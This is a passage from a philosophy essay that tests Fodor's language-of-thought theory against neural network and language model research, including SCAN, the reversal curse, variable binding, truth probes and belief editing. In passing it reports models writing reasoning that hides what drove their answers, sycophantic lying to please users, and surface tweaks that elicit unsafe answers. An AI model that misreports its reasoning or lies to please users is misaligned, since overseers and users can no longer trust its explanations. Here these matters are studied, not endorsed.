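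Someone who knows what "walk twice" means and learns a new verb, "dax", immediately understands "dax twice". Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested whether neural networks can do this. Their task, SCAN, has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and a network has to translate each command into a series of actions. "Jump left", for example, means turning left and then jumping. They used recurrent networks, then the usual choice for machine translation, which read a command one word at a time. They trained each network on 100,000 examples, many of them repeats, and tested it on commands that were not among those examples.

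| New commands in the test | Best network's score |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need longer series of actions than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

The random test was easy because the training had included the parts of each command in similar combinations. The "jump" test is closest to Fodor's examples. The networks had learned "jump", "walk", "walk twice" and "run twice", but they failed on "jump twice". They did better with "turn left" because commands such as "walk left" also involve turning left, so the training had included examples of that action within a longer series.

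Even the successful networks made strange mistakes. One correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". It is hard to imagine a person who understands only the longer command. When Lake and Baroni added combinations with "jump" to the training, the best network's accuracy rose gradually from 38.3% with eight different combinations to 88.4% with 32. On Fodor's account, someone who knows the word and the rule shouldn't need to see examples of them combined.

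*Jump to better conclusions*, a 2018 reply, argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up in which networks had to rearrange familiar words into new phrases such as "jump around right". The networks again failed to learn the rules. Convolutional networks, which have a different design, scored better, but their errors were unsystematic.

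Language models can now do the task with help. In "Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models" (2022), Denny Zhou and colleagues gave an OpenAI model 14 worked examples that showed how to break a command into shorter ones and translate those in order. The model translated at least 99% of commands correctly on every version of SCAN, including the one with longer series of actions. But the examples showed it how to break the commands down, which was much of what the original networks had failed to learn. SCAN had also been public for years, so the model's training data may have included it.

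To avoid that problem, researchers train transformers from scratch on artificial languages. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers are almost perfect at putting known words into familiar grammatical structures, but fail almost completely when they must build new structures, such as longer chains of phrases like "the cup on the table in the kitchen". Some of these failures may come from quirks in the notation the tests use for meanings. When researchers removed the quirks, the transformers improved significantly.

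### Practice at combining

In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who had designed SCAN, published a different approach called meta-learning for compositionality. They trained a transformer on a long series of small, randomly generated languages instead of a single one. In each language, the network saw a few examples and had to interpret new combinations. For example, if "dax" means a red circle, "dax fep" means three red circles and "zup" means a yellow circle, then "zup fep" should mean three yellow circles. The network practised working out rules like the one for "fep", and the researchers then tested it on languages it hadn't seen.

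People who took the same test gave the fully systematic answer about four times in five. The network did about as well and made similar mistakes. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) count the similarity in the network's favour, because a purely symbolic model that always followed the rules would describe people less accurately.

Critics replied that the network was still brittle. As Millière and Buckner recount, it failed on trivial variations of structures it had learned, was sensitive to which label went with which meaning, and couldn't handle more repetitions than its training had included. Someone who understands "three times" can usually understand "five times" too. The 2023 result does show that a network can be as systematic as people are in a short experiment. But Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain a general ability,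 and the network's ability didn't extend far beyond what it was trained on.

### Facts that work in only one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes another surprising failure. The researchers trained language models on invented facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne". When asked about Uriah Hawthorne, the models could not name what he had composed. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the right answer was no more likely than random words. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real facts, correctly naming a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but naming the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

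The models could reverse a fact if it was in their input, so they could understand the reversed sentence. They failed when the fact was stored in their weights. If a model stored this fact as a single inner sentence, we might expect it to recall the fact when asked either question. But the curse may show only that models look facts up in one direction, just as a printed phone book makes it easy to find someone's number and very hard to find out whose number it is. People have similar trouble saying the alphabet backwards.

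More data alone doesn't seem to remove the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, say that it persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and these models did far better on reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that the curse also depends on the training objective. GLM, which learns to fill gaps in a text, got about 80% right on one reversal task, while Llama, which learns to predict the next token, got none. A new training method raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points. So the curse isn't inherent to neural networks, but ordinary next-token training doesn't prevent it.

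### Puzzles with new rules

ARC-AGI-2 tests whether a system can discover a rule it hasn't met before. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In May 2025, François Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0%. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a score of 92.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

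This large improvement makes it hard to argue that systems built on neural networks can't apply new rules. But the scores don't show how the systems do it. They may use something like Fodor's inner sentences, or a large collection of tricks that happens to cover most of the puzzles. Researchers can learn more from smaller networks and simpler tasks, where they can trace each step.

### How a network learned to follow variables

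A programming variable is a name that stands for a value. If a program says `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, then z is 8. To work this out, a system has to link each name to whatever it currently stands for, and the same procedure has to work for any names and numbers. Computers do this by storing each value at an address in memory. Neural networks have no built-in addresses, and critics long doubted that they could learn to link names to values without them.

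In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer with 37.8 million weights on 450,000 short programs. Each program had 16 variable assignments and ended with a query for the value of one variable. The network had to follow a chain of up to four assignments and ignore assignments that belonged to other chains.

At first it learned only that the answer was a number, and got about 12% right. It then learned to pick the number on the first or second line, which was often correct because of how the researchers had generated the programs. This raised its score to 56%. Much later in training, it learned to follow the chains, and its final score on new programs was over 99.9%.

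To see how, the researchers gave the network two programs that differed only in the number at the start of the chain, such as 8 and 3. They copied activations from one run into the other and checked whether the answer changed from 8 to 3. In the early layers, it changed only if they copied the activations at the number. In later layers, they could change it by copying those at the next assignment in the chain, and then at the one after that. The network had passed the value from line to line, although in the longest chains the researchers lost track of it partway. They also found that one part of the activations recorded the number and another recorded the variable's name. Swapping only the part for the number changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time, and swapping the part for the name did so 87% of the time.

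Fodor's theory would lead us to look for this, since a name and a value can each occur without the other and combine in new ways. But the network also kept its shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, it usually sent the number straight to the end without following the chain. A conventional program for this task would follow every chain in the same way.

### Turning words into symbols

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied Llama 3 70B, an ordinary language model that nobody had trained specially for their task. They gave it sequences such as

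cat dog cat
sun pen sun
cup key …

The pattern is ABA, so the next word should be "cup". In other sequences, the pattern was ABB and the answer would be "key". The researchers chose words at random, so the model couldn't rely on which words usually go together. The model got 95% right.

They traced its answers to three groups of attention heads. An attention head is a component that brings information from one place in the text to another. In the example, the process works roughly like this:

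1. At the third word of each complete line, some heads in the early layers look back for a match. The second "cat" matches the first word of its line, so these heads mark it as an A. In "dog cat cat", the last word would match the second word, and they would mark it as a B.
2. At the end of the text, heads in the middle layers look back at the marks on the complete lines. Both lines ended with an A, so these heads predict another A, without yet settling which word it will be.
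3. Heads in the later layers find the word that fills the A position in the unfinished line, which is "cup", and the model outputs it.

The researchers tested this by comparing "cat dog cat" with "dog cat cat". Both end with "cat", but that word is an A in the first and a B in the second. When they copied the activations for the last word from the second kind of line into the first, the model shifted towards "key", as it should if those activations record the word's role. They also switched off the heads they had identified, a few at a time, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to switch off almost all the other heads in the same layers to get the same effect.

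The model didn't fully separate words from roles, since the activations that recorded the role also contained some information about the particular word. Yang and colleagues therefore think the model carries out these steps only approximately.

### What makes a network systematic?

Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that nothing about neural networks guarantees that they are systematic, as people are. Li and Webb (2026) begin to answer this objection in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* They trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns, then changed the activations that should record the role and counted how often the network's answer switched to the one the other pattern required.

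With a vocabulary of 100 words, the networks learned to complete new sequences correctly, but the answer switched only 5% of the time, so they had apparently found some other method. With 500 words or more, it switched almost every time. More patterns had the same effect as more words. With 100 words but ten patterns instead of two, the answer switched 95% of the time. Networks with small vocabularies also developed the symbolic method if they were trained for long enough.

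In another experiment, every word appeared in only one role during training, as if "John" could only be the subject of a verb. The researchers then tested the networks with the roles swapped. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, but those with larger vocabularies succeeded.

The network's design mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of transformers that seem suited to handling symbols, and the answers still switched at least 90% of the time on average. They also tried a plain network with no attention heads. Its answers switched every time, though it took about twice as long to train.

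So a network's systematicity need not be an accident of its wiring. Varied examples make it hard to succeed by learning about particular words, so training favours a method that works for any word. If people's experience is varied enough, this is at least the right kind of explanation for Fodor and Pylyshyn's law. But the tasks were tiny, and the networks only partly reproduced what happens in Llama. They marked the roles similarly but applied the pattern by a different method, and nobody yet knows how the plain network applies it.

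### Which half of the dilemma?

The recurrent networks that couldn't "jump twice" are the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn thought couldn't explain systematicity. The transformers that follow variables and complete patterns are harder to dismiss, because they have reusable representations of roles and values, and changing those representations changes the answer in the expected way. It is less clear whether these transformers simply implement a language of thought.

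Yang and colleagues come closest to saying that neural networks combine ideas as Fodor said a mind must. They think their results partly vindicate Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the model they studied succeeds by developing its own form of symbol processing. They add that the model learned to do this, so the results count against the view that symbols must be innate.

Others think a network can be systematic without symbols in Fodor's sense. Millière and Buckner describe a mechanism in language models that links things to their properties by addition. Given a text in which Alice is friendly and Bob is tall, the model adds one numerical label to its representations of "Alice" and "friendly", and another to those of "Bob" and "tall". To describe Bob, it retrieves the property with Bob's label. Nothing in the model resembles the sentence "Bob is tall" with its words side by side. Fodor and McLaughlin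 would probably deny that these representations have real parts, as they did with Smolensky's grids, while Aydede could reply that adding labels is another way to build a sentence. This disagreement is more about what counts as a symbol than about what the network does.

Griffiths and colleagues argue that networks only approximate symbolic systems, and that people probably do too. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and how it solves it. Logic and grammar may describe the problem correctly even if nothing in the system applies their rules exactly. For example, they point out that both people and language models are more likely to accept a bad argument if its conclusion is believable. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models have a general mechanism for simple logical arguments, but that information about the world can override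 it.

Fodor could treat such errors as interference with a process that is symbolic underneath, as he did with human errors of memory and attention. This reply works less well for the network that followed variables, because its first-line shortcut is a different way of getting the right answer, not interference with a symbolic process. The network handles some programs much as a symbolic system would and others by a learned shortcut, so it is best described as approximating such a system. Llama's role markers, which still carry traces of particular words, also suggest approximation.

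Even if a network did implement a language of thought exactly, this would be more interesting than Fodor and Pylyshyn suggested. Fodor thought the inner language had to be innate, but a network that learned one from examples would show how a system could acquire a language it didn't start with.

Fodor's followers have a good reply, however. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that today's networks show these abilities only after training on the products of symbolic systems, such as language, mathematics and computer code. If English is systematic because human thought is, then a language model learned its systematicity from the people who produced its training data, and we still have to explain theirs. Children also learn from other people's language, but from perhaps 10 to 100 million words rather than trillions, and networks trained on that little text are much less impressive.

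These experiments make it plausible that the coding agent's network represents "parse_date" and "missing" separately and links them, as Fodor's account requires, but they don't show that it does, because none of them examined such an agent. Finding this structure also wouldn't be enough to show that the agent has a belief, because the same structure could occur in a question or a supposition.

### How does a mind find what is relevant?

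Fodor thought that computation over an inner language could explain only part of the mind. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), he doubted that it could explain how people find what is relevant among all their beliefs.

A rule such as "from A & B, conclude A" applies to a sentence because of the sentence's own form, but whether a thought is relevant depends on your other beliefs and plans. In Fodor's example, the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow upsets your plans if you meant to sail to Chicago, but not if you meant to drive. The inner sentence has the same form in both cases, so a process that responds only to its form can't determine whether the thought matters.

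A computer could compare the sentence with every other belief, but Fodor thought this would take a real mind far too long. It could instead use rules of thumb to decide which beliefs to check, but choosing the right rule for the situation again seems to require knowing what is relevant. Fodor didn't expect neural networks to do any better.

Language models do much better than Fodor expected, at least with information in their input. If we give one a forecast of no wind and a plan to sail, it will usually point out the problem. For each token, an attention head calculates how much weight to give to every earlier one, and training adjusts these weightings to favour the tokens that help with prediction. In a text of 1,000 tokens, one head compares about 500,000 pairs. So the model does compare everything with everything, which he thought impractical, but only within its input, and it uses fast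 arithmetic rather than reasoning about each pair.

A model is less reliable with what it learned in training. Because of the reversal curse, a model that has learned who composed "Abyssal Melodies" can't use that fact when someone asks about the composer, Uriah Hawthorne. Models also respond to details that should be irrelevant. Griffiths and colleagues note that unusual capitals, spelling mistakes or a change of tone can lead a model to give an unsafe answer to a dangerous request.

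None of this refutes what Fodor said about rules that respond to the form of one sentence at a time, because attention makes a model's representation of "no wind" depend on the rest of the text. If anything, attention's success supports his view that such rules wouldn't explain how a mind judges relevance. But it counts against the broader suspicion that no computation could judge relevance well, since a language model runs on an ordinary computer.

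The problem also arises when a software project is too large to fit into the coding agent's input. The agent then has to choose which files to open before it can compare anything. If parse_date is in a file it never opens, the agent may treat the function as missing and write it again.

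## Have researchers found beliefs inside language models?

If the coding agent believes that parse_date is missing, Fodor's theory implies that something inside the agent represents the function as missing and affects what the agent does. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor proposed that a psychological theory posits beliefs and desires if it posits states that meet three conditions, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply to AI:

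- We can evaluate the states by what they mean. A belief, for example, is true or false.
- The states have causal powers.
- The generalisations of everyday psychology are largely true of them. For example, someone who wants working code, and believes that a missing function is the only thing wrong with it, will usually write the function.

A state can meet the second condition without meeting the third. Suppose the sentence "parse_date is missing" makes an agent stop work because adding it exceeds the agent's memory limit. Any other sentence of the same length would have had the same effect. Fodor's theory requires a state whose effects make sense given what the state means.

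Fodor doesn't require an explicit representation for everything we might truly say a system believes. His slogan in *Psychosemantics* was "no intentional causation without explicit representation", so on his view a system has to represent only the thoughts that cause what it does. Dennett's chess program tends to bring its queen out early without containing any instruction to do so. Similarly, a language model might tend to write cautious code without any inner state that means "write cautious code". But if the model uses the fact that a function is missing to work out what to do, Fodor would expect it to represent that fact, whether in stored text, in its activations or in its weights.

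### Sentences in a file

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the agents in the simulated town of Smallville clearly meet Fodor's conditions. A sentence in an agent's memory stream can be true or false, it affects what the agent does, and we can use it to predict the agent's behaviour. They conclude that these agents have a language of thought, and that it is English.

However, Fodor introduced the inner language partly to explain how people learn to understand languages like English. The sentences in the file also affect the agent's plan only after the network turns them into activations. Those activations may be a better candidate for the belief than the file, which is more like a diary.

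In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can hold beliefs. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know. His notebook says the museum is on 53rd Street, and they argued that he believes this because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. If they are right, the agent's file could hold beliefs too. But Otto has to understand what he reads, so we would still need to know what happens in the network when the agent reads its file.

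Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which looks even more like thinking in English. Chalmers (2025) warns in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that these steps often give a false or incomplete account of what led to the answer. He cites a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who gave models multiple-choice questions after some worked examples. In one test, they reordered the options so that the correct answer in every example was A. The models then tended to choose A even when it was wrong, and the explanations they wrote for that choice didn't mention the pattern.

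Those models are long out of date, but newer evidence also suggests that we can't simply read an agent's reasons from its text. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied agents that move around a simple grid. Their preferences among actions usually settled well before they finished writing their reasoning. Changes in the correctness of their explicit beliefs explained only a small fraction of the changes in their choices.

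The same study found that editing the written reasoning strongly changed which actions the agents preferred. The text could still be an unreliable record, just as the minutes of a meeting can determine what the staff do next while leaving out the real reason for the decision. So if the coding agent writes "parse_date is missing, so I should add it", that sentence may well help to cause the repair, but it may not report everything that caused it.

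### Reading a board from activations

Fodor said that a chess program has to represent the board. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested something similar in 2023 with Othello, a simpler game in which two players place black and white pieces on 64 squares. They trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without telling it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to continue the lists with legal moves, and there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them all.

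To find out whether the model kept track of the board, the researchers recorded its activations at many points in many games, together with the true state of each square. They then trained separate classifiers, called probes, to predict from the activations alone whether a square was black, white or blank. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time.

This shows that the activations carry information about the board. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines the information that two variables carry about each other as

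I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X) is our average uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know Y. Suppose X is the colour of a square that is equally likely to be black or white, so H(X) is 1 bit. If we can always tell the colour from the activations Y, then H(X | Y) is 0 and the activations carry the full bit of information about the colour.

But a state can carry information about something without representing it. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but doesn't represent the inks. It represents the streets because people can use it to find their way. He therefore adds three requirements for a representation. The system must be able to use the information, using it must enable robust behaviour, which minor changes in conditions don't disrupt, and the state must be part of the mechanism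 that produces the behaviour. Behaviour can be robust without being successful, as when someone who always reads a map upside down reliably gets lost.

The probes alone couldn't show that Othello-GPT met these further conditions. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, the list of moves determines the board, so even if the activations recorded only the moves, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello and compute the board. The researchers therefore edited the activations so that the probes read a black square as white. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for positions that no legal game could reach, so the model can't have been reproducing moves from similar games.

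Goldstein and Levinstein mention a later finding, from 2024, that some of Othello-GPT's success depends on a patchwork of rules of thumb, which it uses alongside its model of the board. One such rule might link a recent move on one square directly to a legal move on another. Fodor can allow that the network follows these rules without representing them, as the chess program does when it brings out its queen. But when a rule produces a move without using the network's representation of the board, that representation doesn't explain the move. The explanation "It chose that square because it took e4 to be black" could therefore be true of some moves but not others.

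Othello-GPT therefore has states that can be true or false and that affect its output in ways that fit their content, which is much of what Fodor required. But the model only predicts legal moves and doesn't try to win, so everyday generalisations about how beliefs and desires work together hardly apply to it.

### Facts in the weights

A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers calls this a dispositional belief, as opposed to an active judgement, and suggests that a network's weights hold its dispositional beliefs while its activations hold its judgements. On this view, the coding agent's belief about parse_date would be in its activations, and its beliefs about how Python works would be in its weights.

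In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to locate such a stored fact in a language model called GPT-J. Chalmers describes the method, known as causal tracing:

1. They gave the model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and recorded its activations. It answered "Paris".
2. They ran it again but corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer answered "Paris".
3. They restored the original activations in one place at a time, to see where this brought the answer back.

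The activations that mattered most, apart from those just before the output, were in a middle layer. The researchers adjusted that layer so that the model answered "Rome". The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome, so the change affected more than one sentence.

A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome didn't continue the words "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers adds that such edits seem to affect particular words, since models handled "cheese" and the French "fromage" separately. A person who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would also conclude that Rome had a tower called the Eiffel Tower, whichever of her languages she was using. Slocum and colleagues also found that direct edits worked poorly for implanting false beliefs.

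William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in 1990 that networks might not have separate stored beliefs. We normally assume that one belief can explain an action while another plays no part. A man may believe both that it will rain and that his umbrella matches his coat, and take the umbrella only because he expects rain. If a network stores all its facts together in the same weights, and all the weights contribute to every answer, it is hard to say which stored belief produced an answer. The Eiffel Tower edit is some evidence against their view, because it could target one fact in one layer. But the edit's failures suggest that it changed an association between words more than a belief about the tower.

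Fodor could accept either result. He required inner sentences only for beliefs that play a part in reasoning or action, so the weights only have to produce a suitable representation when the model needs one. They needn't contain a sentence about the Eiffel Tower.

### How to train a truth probe

The researchers who studied Othello needed a separate probe for each square. A truth probe is more ambitious, since it is supposed to tell us whether the model takes *any* given sentence to be true. To train one, researchers collect true and false sentences and run the model on each. They record the activations for the last token at some layer, then train a classifier to separate the true sentences from the false ones. The simplest kind gives each sentence the score

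s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The hs are the activations, and training sets the ws and b. A positive score means "true". Training the probe amounts to searching for a direction in which the activations for true sentences lie further along than those for false ones.

Researchers train the probe on what is actually true, but they want to know what the model takes to be true, so they have to use sentences the model almost certainly gets right. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to using brain scans to work out whether someone believes a claim she is considering.

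In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported that probes of this kind were very accurate. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the test included no negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". When they added some, accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% (guessing would give 50%). This happened even when they trained the probes on other negated sentences.

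A probe can fail like this if it detects something that usually accompanies truth. Suppose it detects only whether a city and a country belong together:

| Sentence | Do the names belong together? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is the capital of Spain | No | No |
| Paris is not the capital of France | Yes | No |
| Paris is not the capital of Spain | No | Yes |

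This probe would be right about every sentence without "not" and wrong about every sentence with it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found almost exactly this pattern in the early layers of a model. Probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on such facts from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 they systematically classified true negated sentences as false and false ones as true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negations well. Perhaps the early layers represent that the names belong together, and the model processes "not" only later.

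### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed that an inner representation counts as belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards, which they call accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

A representation is accurate if it is mostly right about things we expect the model to know. The reason for this standard is that true beliefs should help explain why language models do so well. Probes on simple facts now meet it easily, but so would a probe for "most Westerners believe this" or "this is true and easy to check online", because both usually match the truth on uncontroversial questions. Adding negations to the test is easy, but separating truth from popular opinion is much harder because the test sentences have to be ones that nobody disputes.

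Coherence requires the readings to fit together. If the probe reads "Paris is in France" as true, it should read "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the result. We can check this even when we don't know the answer. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model shouldn't be confident both that it is even and that it is odd. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues used this idea to design a probe without using information about which sentences were true. Herrmann and Levinstein found that it was fragile too. Many things besides the model's own beliefs are coherent, including what most Westerners believe. The middle-layer probes of 2026 do better with negation, which is one part of coherence.

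Coherent beliefs can also come in degrees. Smolin and Wilder could predict a model's answers about a case from one number, but the activations behind such a number may not lie along a straight line. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), researchers gave a model a toy task in which it had to track the mean and spread of a distribution. As either changed, the model's activations moved along a curve. If beliefs often have this shape, pushing activations in a straight line may take them off the curve, into states the model doesn't normally enter.

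Uniformity means that the same method of reading should work for every subject, from the positions of cities to the sizes of numbers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on truths of definition, fact, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on one kind usually worked on the others, but it failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model says something false to please the user, and on one other kind of lying. A probe trained on all the kinds together performed well everywhere, so some direction separates true from false across all of them. But the researchers found other directions that worked only for particular kinds, and posttraining had moved sycophantic lying further from the rest.

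A probe trained only on ordinary facts isn't reliable when a model may just be trying to please an insistent user, which is when a probe would be most useful.

Fodor need not require uniformity, because his "belief box" is a functional role, which a network might fill in different ways for different topics. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that uniformity is partly a matter of convenience, because we can't do much with a representation if we have to search for it again each time.

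### Does the model use what the probe reads?

The last standard, use, comes closest to Fodor's requirement that mental states be causes. The model must rely on the representation, in a way appropriate to a belief, when it generates text. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. It recommends the umbrella, and we then shift its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If it now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief.

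This is harder to test than whether a model uses its representation of a plural noun, because a belief's effect on behavior depends on what the believer wants. A model that aims to deceive needs accurate beliefs as much as an honest one does, but it will write something different. Still, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which researchers made models more truthful by pushing their activations along a truth direction.

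*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) tests whether two fine-tuned models that make recommendations, BayesLM and OracleLM, use the beliefs they encode. The researchers inserted a different belief into each model's activations and checked whether its recommendation changed to match. BayesLM scored 0.77 and OracleLM 0.52, where chance is about 0.5. Changing the activations at random had almost no effect on BayesLM, so its answers changed because of the inserted belief and not because of the disturbance. OracleLM also encoded beliefs that researchers could read, but it apparently made little use of them.

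Even in BayesLM, editing a single position in a single layer had no effect, so the researchers had to make the change across many tokens and layers. In some upper layers, they could still read the belief, but editing it no longer changed the recommendation. Similarly, agents in the grid-world study sometimes acted badly although their activations still contained the information they needed to act well.

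These studies used different models and tested different standards, so they don't show that any one representation meets all four. A successful probe alone shows even less, because it may have detected popular opinion instead of truth, or information the model never uses. If it finds several candidates, we may be unable to tell which one the model relies on, as with the many algorithms that fit one small network. A representation that the model does use could still be a supposition or a goal instead of a belief.

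### A log of thoughts

Chalmers thinks interpretability researchers should pay more attention to such differences. If we find that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, we don't know whether it is representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If we find the whole proposition, we still don't know whether the system has it as a goal or believes that someone else does. He calls the attempt to find out "propositional interpretability", and proposes that its long-term aim should be a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes as they change. In a game of chess, the log might record the goal of winning, then an 80% confident judgement that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move.

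No log could list every attitude a system has, because a system that believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that Paris is in France or pigs can fly, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests recording only the active or most important attitudes.

Current methods fall well short of this. A standard probe finds only what researchers trained it to find. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a model's activations as a short list of active features, are more open-ended. Anthropic used one with 34 million possible features on Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. But most such features are at best concepts, which, unlike beliefs, can't be true or false.

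In 2024 Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt came closer to finding whole propositions. They trained one probe to find names in a model's activations, such as "Greg", and another to find countries, such as "Italy". A third probe matched names to countries, so together the probes could recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. This result fits Fodor's view, because the proposition has parts that can recur in others. However, the method covers only a few kinds of statement, and it detects what the model represents as true but not desires.

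Chalmers doesn't claim that a complete log would prove that a system has beliefs. He avoids that dispute by defining "generalised" attitudes that don't require a mind, and he thinks even a thermostat plausibly has one when it represents the temperature as 60 degrees. Accepting the log still leaves open which of its entries are beliefs.

### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic described a way to find some of what a model is thinking about but hasn't said. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the "Jacobian lens", which estimates how strongly a model's activations dispose it to say each word, either immediately or later. Leaving out a rescaling step, the score for a word is

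score = u · (J h)

Here h is the list of activations at some layer, and u is the list of numbers the network uses to score that word at the end. J is a table of how much a small change in each activation in h changes the final activations. The researchers averaged these effects over 1,000 texts so that J would reflect what the model can generally put into words, rather than what it is about to output.

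They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the activations for "spider" with those for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time. Swapping the intermediate step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer directly, which suggests that the "ant" activations didn't change the answer simply because they already encoded "6".

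The model also used the same representation to answer different questions. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 questions of various kinds, the replacement worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. This resembles what Quilty-Dunn and colleagues call inferential promiscuity, one of their marks of a language of thought, although the method failed in many trials.

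The lens also showed a model detecting a bug in code it was reading, so it might help with our coding agent. But in its basic form it can only find concepts that correspond to a single token, and "parse_date" is probably several. It also gives a list of words, so if it showed "function" and "missing", we would still have to find out whether the model had combined them and whether it took the result to be true.

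One experiment makes it hard to say what a model believes. Researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish followed by a question, and replaced its representation of "Spanish" with "French" as it processed the question. The model then answered that the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in the same language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish, and when the researchers inserted a French sentence, it still detected the change of language. They found the same pattern with eight passages.

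Fodor could say that the model uses one representation as a premise in its reasoning, while other processes handle the Spanish without using that representation. If so, the altered model believes that the passage is in French. Ryle would point out that it still writes Spanish and treats French as an interruption, much as his doubtful skater calls the ice safe but stays near the edge. Part of the result may also have a simpler explanation. The researchers changed only the activations for the question, so the model could presumably still get information about the language from the passage itself.

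## Are the words and states of a language model about anything?

A belief has to be about something, or it couldn't be true or false. If the coding agent believes that parse_date is missing, some state of the agent must be about that function. Putnam gave up functionalism partly because he accepted semantic externalism, the view that what a state is about depends on the thinker's surroundings and history as well as on what is inside the thinker.

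### Twin Earth

In 1975 Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except for the liquid in its rivers and taps. People there call it "water", and it looks and tastes like water, but it is XYZ, a different chemical from H₂O. Suppose that in 1750, before chemists knew what water was, an English speaker on Earth had an exact double on Twin Earth with the same thoughts, feelings and habits. When they said "water", the speaker on Earth was referring to H₂O and his double to XYZ.

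Philosophers had long assumed that knowing a word's meaning is being in a certain psychological state, and that the meaning determines what the word refers to. Putnam argued that these assumptions can't both be true, because the two men are in the same psychological state but their words refer to different liquids. Tyler Burge and others extended the argument to beliefs. The extended argument counts against functionalism, since two thinkers with the same functional organisation may have different beliefs.

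In *Brains in a vat*, the opening chapter of *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam (1981) says that he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concept of one is exactly the same as his concept of the other. But when he says "elm" he still refers to elms, because he relies on experts who can tell the difference. He had earlier called this arrangement the division of linguistic labour.

Suppose that companies on Earth and Twin Earth train identical networks on identical text. The two models have the same weights and, given the same input, the same activations. If their words refer to anything, "water" refers to H₂O in the Earth model and XYZ in the Twin Earth model, and nobody could discover this by examining the networks alone. A probe can detect that a state occurs with talk of water, but researchers also need to know where the text came from to tell whether that talk is about H₂O or XYZ.

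### The ant, the vat and the typewriter

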